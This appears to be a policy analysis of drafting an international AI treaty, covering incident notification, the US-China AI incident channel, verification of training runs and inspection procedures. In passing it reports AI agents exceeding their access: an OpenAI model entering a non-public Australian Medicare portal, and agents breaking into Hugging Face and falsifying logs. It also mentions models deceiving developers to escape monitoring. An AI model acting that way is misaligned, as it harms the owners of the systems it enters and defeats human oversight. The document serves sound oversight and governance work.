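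For data centres, the argument is over how early to report them. The IAEA once required states to submit the design of a new nuclear plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the early 1990s, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, it began requiring the design as soon as a state decided to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it had gone back to the older rule, and it declared its underground enrichment plant at Fordow only in September 2009, days before Western leaders exposed it. The IAEA held that Iran could not change the arrangement on its own, but under the older rule Iran could argue that it had declared the plant early.

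A duty to report a data centre when it switches on would leave the same gap. A duty to report every decision to build would produce too many reports of projects that never get financed, and companies would object to revealing their investment plans. A workable middle point is to require a report at the start of construction or the first large order for chips, whichever comes first.

### Draft laws and subsidies

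WTO members have very different records on two kinds of notification. One covers draft technical regulations that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade. Members must notify these while they can still change the draft, and the responsible committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. The EU notified its draft AI Act this way in 2021. Members have recently sent more than 4,000 such notices a year. Nobody knows how many are missing, because there is no complete list of the world's technical regulations, but exporters quickly notice unannounced rules and complain to their governments.

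The number of WTO members that must file subsidy notices is known, so compliance can be measured, and it is poor. More than a year after the 2021 and 2023 deadlines, roughly half of the members had still filed nothing. Some are small states with few officials. Others have a motive for not filing, since a notice of a large subsidy gives rivals evidence for a complaint.

Notification of AI laws would resemble the better of these two. Most governments publish their laws anyway, and foreign companies would point out any that a government forgot to report. A suitable model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement that parties report the laws they have passed to carry out the treaty. Such notices are useful early in an agreement's life, although they show only that a regulator has certain powers, not that it uses them.

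### Why governments keep quiet

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the United States and the EU had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The health regulations are supposed to restrain such measures but did not, which showed health ministers that prompt reporting can hurt a country's economy.

The choice can be put in one line. Let *R* be the cost of reporting an incident, *S* the cost of being caught having hidden it, and *q* the chance of being caught. A government that looks only to its own interest reports when

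*R* < *q* × *S*.

If a government would lose 3 by reporting and 5 by being exposed, it stays silent unless it puts the chance of exposure above 60 per cent. In the ruthenium case the loss from exposure, *S*, was close to zero, because the scientists' finding had no consequences. Drafters can try to change the loss from reporting, the loss from exposure and the chance of exposure.

Protection from blame lowers *R*. Under the WTO's subsidy rules, notifying a measure does not prejudge whether it is lawful. The US aviation regulator goes further and normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a scheme that NASA runs. An AI treaty could offer similar but limited protection. The notice itself should not count as an admission, but other evidence of the same event should remain usable. Otherwise, a government could excuse any breach by reporting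 it.

Allowing third parties to report raises *q*. This worked in the Tanzanian case because WHO had informants and was willing to publish, but it achieves much less if nobody uses the right. WTO members may report each other's subsidies, and in 2011 the United States did so for about 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. Compiling such a list takes a lot of work, and most governments would rather not annoy a trading partner or prompt it to report their own subsidies. This is a reason to give the task to a secretariat, the permanent staff of a treaty body, which can publish the names of late states and query incomplete notices without seeming confrontational.

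The remaining option is to raise *S*. In 2018 the United States, the EU, Japan and others proposed to bar members with overdue notices from chairing WTO committees. In January 2020 the American, European and Japanese trade ministers went further, suggesting that if one member reported another's hidden subsidy, the subsidy would become prohibited unless the second member supplied the missing information in time. WTO members have adopted neither proposal. The 2020 proposal suits AI well because it does not require proof of what a silent state has done. The state can remove the presumption against it at any time by answering.

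None of this helps with a government that does not know what happened, and for AI that will be the usual case.

### The US-China incident channel

The only arrangement for AI incidents between the leading powers began as an American proposal. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent suggested the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent called this a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks, and China did not mention the proposal in its account of the meeting.

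Five days later, each government had published its own version of what the two had accepted. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted. The Chinese text is a list of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

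| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
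| The term | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

Except in their name for AI, the US and Chinese texts match so closely that officials probably negotiated them together. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he wants all US documents to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry responded that it "respects the US side's wording", which falls short of adopting it.

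Both sides evidently mean the same technology, so the difference in wording is cosmetic for now. It could matter later because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and a government that wanted to avoid an awkward notification could argue that an ordinary coding agent doesn't qualify. A short definition in the agreement would remove that excuse and let each side keep its preferred word.

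The trigger for notification has changed with almost every statement. In Manhattan it was a national security event. In the September texts it was any "incident". On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel was for serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he meant incidents involving the notifying government's own models. Suppose a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to shut down an American port. The model is China's in one sense, but nobody in China controls it, and perhaps nobody there knows about the attack. If Beijing must report the attack, it may be unable to fulfil that duty, but if it need not, the channel leaves out every attack of this kind.

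The Straits Times reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese summary listed neither subject. Bessent did not say whether the channel was already working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed better communication on AI risks among the results of their earlier meetings.

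The public texts specify only two parts of a notification duty, the recipient (the other government) and some of the trigger. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of notices the two sides would send. As of 17 November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

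Experts who spoke to VOA differ on which incidents would or should trigger notification. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. An agent that broke in and took nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that touches nuclear command systems.

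Triolo's trigger is better for preventing misunderstandings, because a government that finds a foreign agent in its network cannot tell at first whether the agent got there by accident. It would also produce far more notices, but that burden is tolerable if the first notice is short and handled by technical staff, with a separate and much higher threshold for alerting a president.

What happens after an alert is just as unsettled. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, so a direct line between the two countries does not guarantee that they will talk. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue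 that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed them only in 2024.

Staffing may be the easier problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers illustrate the minimum, with duty officers, standard forms and a translation service. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so someone will have to decide which line to use when the AI is military.

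Washington has set limits on this cooperation. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That makes a joint secretariat unlikely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was ahead. A notice of which system a model entered and how to shut it out reveals little about how the model works, so even a secretive government could send one. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information, which the September texts don't address.

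### What companies have to report

Triolo also told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. A foreign ministry cannot monitor a company's servers, so unless an intelligence agency or a victim notices an incident, the ministry can pass on only what the company has told the government, and only if that information reaches the ministry.

The three main Western sets of rules differ on all these points.

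| Rule | Company's deadline | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | On discovery | State Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the company determines that an incident occurred | A state office for AI |
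| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | "Without undue delay"; under the code 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York's 72-hour limit may not be stricter in practice than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a company has "determined" that an incident occurred, but the company decides when that is and can investigate for a long time first. A better rule would start the period when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

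The definition of a reportable incident matters even more. California counts the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly enters a foreign database would often fall outside all of these categories.

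No American state can commit the federal government. If the US promised China notice within 24 hours, it would be relying on a company that has 15 days to report an incident to California's emergency office, which may then choose whether to forward the report to the federal government. Since November 2025, China's own rules on cybersecurity incidents have given network operators as little as an hour to report serious ones. Those rules are addressed to the operator of the network that suffers the incident, so a developer whose model attacked somebody else's network could read them as not applying.

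### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

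OpenAI found out after 44 to 74 days, depending on the date in August, and Australia found out 10 to 40 days after that. Even if OpenAI found out on 1 August, the assumption most favourable to a faster reporting deadline, more than half of the total delay came before discovery, when no such deadline had begun to run.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest notice if OpenAI found out on 1 August | Latest notice if OpenAI found out on 31 August |
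|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August (day 45) | 1 September (day 75) |
| 72 hours | 4 August (day 47) | 3 September (day 77) |
| 5 days | 6 August (day 49) | 5 September (day 79) |
| 15 days | 16 August (day 59) | 15 September (day 89) |

A 15-day limit might have changed nothing, because if the discovery came at the end of August, the actual notice on day 84 came before that deadline. A 24-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by 9 to 39 days. But on the public facts, it is doubtful that any rule in force required a report, because nobody was hurt and the affected system was in Australia. Shortening the second interval would therefore have required both a short deadline and a trigger that covers unauthorised access without proven harm.

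To shorten the first interval, a treaty would have to make companies look for incidents. It could require developers to review the network records of their agents at fixed intervals and to keep those records where the agents cannot change them. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the nearly 700 agents, built on OpenAI models, that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, by its own account, connected it with its agents. A right for victims to report would not have helped in the case of the Australian portal, because its operators evidently did not notice the visit.

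The US-China channel would not have helped either. The US government could not have passed anything on before August, and the channel would have reached the Chinese government when the affected government was Australia's. A model under training can reach any country with an internet connection, so the duty should be to notify any state the incident affects, including states outside the agreement.

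### A model clause

The following text combines the parts that have worked elsewhere. Its numbers are judgments, and negotiators would have to fill in the thresholds.

> (1) A Party shall notify the affected state and the Secretariat when an AI system developed or operated within its jurisdiction gains unauthorised access to a computer system in another state, or causes death, serious injury or serious disruption of essential services there. This duty applies even if the Party has not established the cause or extent of the harm. (2) The Party shall send a first notice within 24 hours after any of its authorities learns of the event, giving the time, the systems affected, whether the activity continues, how to stop it, and a contact available at all hours. It shall send an update within 72 hours and every seven days until it closes the case. (3) Each Party shall require developers to review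 their AI agents' network records at least every 14 days, to store those records where the agents cannot access them, and to report any event under (1) within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect it. (4) A notice is not an admission of fault. Recipients shall use it only to protect people and systems, and shall not publish technical details without the sender's consent. (5) Any person may report an event to the Secretariat, which shall ask the Party concerned to respond to any credible report. If that Party does not answer within 24 hours, the other Parties may presume that it has failed to notify, until it supplies the information. (6) Each Party shall give 30 days' notice of any training run that it expects to exceed [threshold], shall report any data centre above [size] when construction begins or the operator orders its chips, whichever is earlier, and shall circulate draft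 laws on these subjects 60 days before adoption.

The United States and China could do this without a secretariat by having their two contact points exchange the notices directly. They would then have no neutral office to question a silent party under paragraph 5, so each would have to accuse the other itself.

In the Medicare case, a review every 14 days would have had to cover the 18 June access by 2 July. If the company and its government then each had a day to give notice, Australia would have heard by 4 July, 16 days after the event. That assumes the reviewers would have recognised the access, which is uncertain because agents make enormous numbers of connections during training and most are harmless.

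## Verifying compliance

If China receives notice that an American training run will use 9×10²³ operations, just below the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft, it will want proof. Parties to arms control treaties have checked each other's figures in several ways. A drafter can consider these methods roughly in the order they come into use.

### Declarations, visits and watchers at the gate

A *baseline declaration* lists what each party holds when the treaty begins. New START gave each side 45 days to list its missiles, bombers and bases. Parties to an AI treaty would list data centres, chips and perhaps the largest models already trained, and inspectors would compare what they later found with that list. In 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Past work leaves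 no comparable trace on chips, so inspectors would have to check an AI declaration against sales records, electricity bills and any data-centre logs.

*Routine inspections* show whether the declared sites still match the list. In a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers and trace the cables. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes these techniques as well established, because nuclear inspectors have long compared buildings and equipment with declared plans.

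*Continuous monitoring* covers the time between visits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and could check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Their Soviet and later Russian counterparts did the same in Utah. Neither team needed to see the production line, because a missile could leave only through the gate. Some of the AI proposals rely on a data centre's network link to the outside world, which data must pass through in a similar way.

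In a *challenge inspection*, inspectors visit a site at short notice because another party suspects a violation there. Each state can also use its own *intelligence*, such as satellites, intercepted messages and informants, without anyone's consent. To protect this kind of checking, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in their 1972 agreements not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. An AI treaty could copy that promise almost word for word.

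### How many sites to visit

Routine inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they sample. If 5 per cent of a large number of sites break the rules, the chance that *n* random visits all miss them is 0.95ⁿ. The smallest *n* for which

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

is 59. That is a manageable number. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the chemical weapons inspectorate planned about 240 visits a year to industrial plants before the pandemic.

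The result depends on inspectors recognising every breach they come across. If they recognised only half, they would need 119 visits. It also depends on breaches being fairly common. If only one of 200 declared sites broke the rules, inspectors would have to visit 190 for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to check whether an industry's reports are honest overall, but it is a poor defence against a single deliberate breach, which matters because one site is enough to train a dangerous model. Random visits to declared sites also cannot find a site that is missing from the declaration.

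### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe undeclared sites as the weakest point of the whole system in *How to Catch a GPU*. They compared the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on watching known facilities and less on tracking new chips and finding undeclared ones.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each chip as it left and track it to a declared data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

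Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. The facilities it had identified, all of them large, housed 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, had no known owner. Governments could do better than a small group working from public sources, since they can demand sales records. But the gap is large enough that a state joining the treaty could not assume its rivals' baseline declarations were complete.

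Satellites can help find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One open-source classifier found every known site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may see more. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Electricity records can also help find large data centres, because they draw a steady load day and night. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a suspicious electricity record is a reason to inspect a site but doesn't by itself prove that it is a data centre.

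The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold about 1/600 the size of the sites that satellites reliably find. A treaty with a limit this low has to depend on tracking where chips go after they leave the factory and on people who report violations.

Insiders can be very effective sources of evidence. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted within weeks that it had filled weapons with biological agents, which four years of inspections had not established. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their proposed restrictions on research. A treaty can encourage whistleblowing by requiring each party to protect employees who report to inspectors. Harack and colleagues consider such methods quick to set up but too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own. An employee who answers questions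 about one project may also reveal secrets about another.

| What inspectors or analysts observe | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Feasible now, with the manufacturers' help |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Works now from about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity use | A heavy, steady load, and roughly how much computing it could support | Works now if utilities cooperate |
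| Equipment inside declared sites | Whether chips and cables match the declaration | Works now, with access |
| Activity on the chips and records of training runs | What a run did and how many operations it used | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Works now, but unevenly |

Most verification methods that work today show where computing capacity is. Methods for checking how it is used, which a limit on training requires, still need development. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they tried today, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere in the report they estimate, more optimistically, that a crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. These estimates come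 from people who want the work done, and the time starts to run only when governments pay for it.

In the meantime, some of the tools could be tested in the enforcement of American export controls, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. It describes video inspection of data centres as relatively established, along with checks on whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business. Audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer would be new but could use existing technology. A trial would show which methods work, but it might not make them acceptable to China, which opposes the controls and may distrust tools first used to enforce them.

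### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Suppose state A claims that a training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations and no data of a forbidden kind. State B wants proof, but A will not hand over the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) because B could then run a copy. The Oxford scheme would let A prove the claim in seven steps.

1. Inspectors from both states examine A's data centre and confirm which machines it contains and how they connect. Cameras, seals and other sensors then reveal whether anyone alters the equipment.
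2. The two states build a second, smaller data centre, preferably in a neutral country. Both guard it, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.
3. While the model trains, verification hardware in A's data centre turns each block of data into a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the data from the string, and nobody can find other data that would produce the same string. B receives the strings, and A keeps the full record.
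4. Later, A sends the record in encrypted form to the neutral centre. B sends the tests it wants to run, also encrypted.
5. The neutral computers calculate the strings again from A's record and compare them with the ones B already holds. A match proves that A has submitted the original data.
6. The computers then run B's tests. They can add up the operations, search the training data, and repeat selected stretches of the training to see whether these really lead to the weights A recorded.
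7. Both states receive the result, such as "compliant", and the neutral centre erases everything else.

B sees the strings and the result but never the weights. It still learns a little about the model from each result, and could learn a lot from a thousand well-chosen tests. A treaty should therefore specify what kinds of test B may run and how many. A also wants to read B's test software to make sure that it does not copy secrets, while B wants to hide the questions so that A cannot prepare the model for them. Harack and colleagues suggest letting A inspect the code but not the questions, and using further software to check that the questions serve their declared purpose. They treat this as an open problem.

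The strings in step 3 can come from AI chips or from special-purpose hardware in the network. Some leading AI chips already have *confidential computing*, a feature that lets a chip prove which program it is running while keeping the data secret. But neither state can fully check such a chip, because examining its whole structure would destroy it. The network hardware is simple enough for both states to inspect, or to jointly manufacture using older technology. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices of this general type within months, though nobody has yet shown that they work at scale. Adding new verification features to AI chips would take several years, because factories would have to produce the new chips and companies would have to replace the old ones.

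*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. Somebody still has to analyse the recording, and the method does not cover undeclared computers.

The scheme has two weaknesses that matter more now than when its designers proposed it. First, it cannot by itself verify computing that uses outside tools such as the internet, because neither state controls what those tools return. At least some frontier development now uses such tools, as in the Medicare case. Second, the neutral centre would hold both powers' most valuable models, if only for hours, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. They call the centre's feasibility a major crux for the future of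 AI verification.

### The challenge inspection and the clock

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known procedure for inspecting a suspected site. A party that suspects another sends an inspection request to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the other state may not refuse it.

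| Latest time after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours | The inspectors can arrive in the country |
| 24 hours | The state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 48 hours | The state must have brought the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 120 hours | The state must let them in |

Much of this time goes on settling the perimeter, the line around the area under inspection. The inspected state may reject the line in the request and propose a wider one, and the two sides can then negotiate for up to 72 hours. Inspectors have 84 hours inside the perimeter under *managed access*, which means the state may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and let inspectors choose only a random selection of rooms. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to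 resolve the suspicion in another way. Inspectors may also need a search warrant for a private site.

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the convention has been in force since 1997 and governments have accused each other of breaches. After the Salisbury attack, Britain blamed Russia and asked the inspectorate to analyse samples, but it did not ask for an inspection in Russia. The usual explanation is that an accuser would embarrass itself and clear its rival if inspectors found nothing. Governments can also be reluctant to be inspected themselves. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984, but its 1998 law lets the president refuse one on security grounds.

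For AI, the procedure would also be too slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that puts 40 per cent of their capacity to useful work performs

100,000 × 989×10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4×10¹⁹ operations a second,

and therefore reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours. In the 120 hours before inspectors got in, it could complete 17 such runs one after another. Only a cluster of fewer than about 5,900 H100s would still be short of the limit when they arrived, and only if the accuser had sent its request at the moment the run began.

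Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set a higher limit, banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The same data centre would need more than nine months to reach that limit, so inspectors who arrived on the fifth day would find the run barely started. The timetable for chemical inspections is therefore workable for very high limits, but far too slow for one as low as MIRI's.

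A low limit requires continuous monitoring of anything that can change within hours: the running total of operations in each large cluster, the traffic on its outside link and the sensors that detect tampering. In the example, even an alarm at half the limit would leave only three and a half hours, enough for a duty officer to telephone but not for a delegation to travel. Chips that work only while they hold a valid licence could stop a run automatically, but no reliable chip licensing system exists yet.

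The operator has to record whatever inspectors cannot watch as it happens, in a form that nobody can change afterwards. These records cover the training data and code, copies of the weights saved at intervals, power readings and the commitments for network traffic. Periodic visits are enough to check buildings, cables and chip counts, which change slowly. With the records, inspectors who arrive late can reconstruct a training run that ended days earlier and could prove a breach, although the model would already exist by then.

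Nuclear inspection offers a better timetable and a way around the embarrassment. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors can normally visit a location on 24 hours' notice, or a building on a site where they are already working on two. They may go simply to confirm that nothing is undeclared there, so a visit does not have to begin with one government accusing another. Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for hardware, where a lost signal or a late licence request would lead automatically to a closer look. A clause could combine these ideas:

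> (1) Each Party shall ensure that the operator of any cluster above [size] continuously records the cluster's operations, its power draw and cryptographic commitments for all outside traffic, sends the totals and commitments to the Inspectorate, and keeps the full records for five years. (2) Inspectors may visit any declared cluster on 24 hours' notice without giving a reason, and any other location on 48 hours' notice if they state the question they want to resolve. (3) From the moment it receives notice, the Party shall preserve all records and equipment at the location. (4) If monitoring equipment stops reporting for more than one hour, inspectors may visit at once. (5) The Party may protect information unrelated to the inspection, but shall offer the inspectors another way to answer their question.

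Paragraph 3 adapts the chemical inspectors' practice of recording vehicles that leave a site. The evidence in a data centre is mainly files, so a duty to preserve them is more useful than a guard at the exit.

### Military and trade secrets

The main objection to inspections is that inspectors could spy. The objection has some historical support. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspection mission to listen to Iraqi security communications. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, in part because inspectors would have had to examine the laboratories of the civilian biotechnology industry. A frontier AI laboratory raises both security and commercial concerns, because the armed forces may use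 its models and its training methods are worth billions to a competitor.

States can limit what verification reveals. Total power use shows little about what a computer is doing, and the Oxford scheme keeps sensitive data inside a building that both sides guard. States can also agree to inspect a run only after a delay, when its methods may have lost some of their value. Governments can make later inspections easier to accept by not putting AI data centres on military bases. A check sacrifices no secrecy if it reveals only what a rival's intelligence service already knows.

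Secrets are easier to protect when computers do the inspecting, because an operator can erase a computer's memory but not a person's. The Oxford scheme, by Harack and colleagues, therefore reserves human assessors for disputes that software cannot settle, and discusses barring them afterwards from jobs with governments or leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, because the technical alternatives are not ready, and concede that sensitive information may leak. For the next few years, a treaty would have to be either weaker or more intrusive than the Oxford scheme.

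Compliance is hardest to verify for weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. An inspector would have to establish that the software in a drone cannot fire without a human, or that the installed model is the approved one. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so armed forces will resist disclosing the design. Military software also changes often, so a successful inspection would give little assurance about the software a month later. The least speculative option is for armed forces to log each use of a weapon and let a neutral body examine the logs afterwards, perhaps years later.

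Human control of military decisions is the one restraint on AI that Trump and Xi are said to have agreed on in Shenzhen, and it falls in the category that outsiders are least able to check. A limit on large training runs in civilian data centres would be much easier to verify, though politically much harder to accept.

Trade agreements further complicate verification. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) forbids each government to demand the source code of software owned by a person from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. Companies wanted the rule to stop governments from passing foreign technology to local competitors. However, the article's second paragraph allows a regulator or court to require a company to preserve its code and make it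 available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

A Canadian regulator that suspected a breach could therefore ask an American company for its training code. It is less clear whether Canada could require every foreign developer to submit code before selling a model, since that is a general condition of sale rather than a specific inspection. The exception also does not mention international inspectors, who are not a regulatory body of any member. The drafters had in mind programs that people write, so it is unclear whether model weights count as source code.

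The ban on requiring access to source code in the Trans-Pacific trade agreement of 2018 covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The United States stopped supporting such a ban in WTO negotiations in October 2023, to leave room for domestic regulation of technology. An AI treaty can avoid most of the conflict with these bans if the national regulator requests the code for a specific inspection and gives the treaty body only its findings. Parties that also belong to the same trade agreement could jointly declare that such requests fall within that agreement's exception.

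### Systems that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more radical proposal, which is to build compliance into the AI itself. States would deploy AI agents that loyally carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For example, if a treaty forbade cyberattacks on power grids, an agent would refuse an officer's order to disable a foreign grid. If every state's agents behaved this way, governments would not need to monitor each agent as intrusively. The proposal covers agents that states deploy, not those of private companies.

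Training AI agents to object to instructions that would breach a treaty is attractive where agents carry out a large share of a government's work. Officials who want to respect the treaty cannot read every instruction that passes between thousands of agents, and an agent that objects would catch mistakes before they caused harm. This would build on existing practice, since many developers already train models to follow written principles.

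Using treaty-following agents to reassure a rival is circular. State B gains confidence only if it can establish that State A's agents are treaty-following and that A has not replaced them since. That requires B to verify which model is running on A's computers, perhaps in A's armed forces, which Harack and colleagues found so difficult. The proposal could reduce the number of actions B has to watch, but only after B has solved the harder problem of checking the agents.

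The agents would also have to be reliable, and this year's record is poor. A government cannot safely entrust its treaty obligations to a system that falsifies logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack reportedly did.

Agents that follow a treaty also have to interpret it. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having them apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or special rules and tribunals set up under the treaty. Neither approach would help much with a text that the drafters left vague on purpose. American and Chinese agents told to respect the Shenzhen understanding could easily disagree about what counts as "major", each choosing the reading that suits its owner. The method is far better suited to precise prohibitions, such as a list of networks that no agent may enter.

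For now, treaty-following agents make more sense as a safeguard within a government than as a substitute for inspection. A treaty could encourage parties to use them and require parties to log each refusal in records that inspectors may examine. A pattern of refusals would give inspectors a reason to ask who gave the orders.

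## Consultation rights and the finding of a breach

Before governments respond to a suspected breach, somebody has to ask the suspected state for an explanation, wait for it, discuss it with that state, have experts test it, and decide whether a breach occurred. Treaties differ mostly in which of these steps that state can stall.

### The chemical weapons procedure

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the fullest set of steps. Any party that doubts another's compliance can demand clarification. The other party must answer within 10 days and explain how its information resolves the matter, so a bare denial is not enough. The requesting party can also go through the Executive Council, which forwards the request within 24 hours and informs all the other parties. A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to clear up the doubts.

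| Step | Who can start it | Can the suspect refuse? | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any party | No, it must answer within 10 days | The questioner can ask the Council to press for more |
| Expert assessment | The Council, if the questioner finds the answer inadequate | It can withhold data but cannot stop the experts | They report on the information they have |
| Council meeting | The questioner, if still dissatisfied | It can stay away | The Council can recommend measures without it |
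| Meeting of all parties | The questioner, after 60 days or sooner if urgent, with support from a third of the parties | It can stay away | The parties can recommend measures without it |
| Challenge inspection | Any party, at any time | No | Refusal is itself a breach |
| Finding | The Council, after reading the inspectors' report | It can argue its case but has no veto | The Council can refer the case to all parties |

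States have met the deadline for an answer without explaining their conduct. In October 2021, 45 states used the procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, denied responsibility and sent back its own questions. The 45 states called the reply inadequate, but none requested an inspection.

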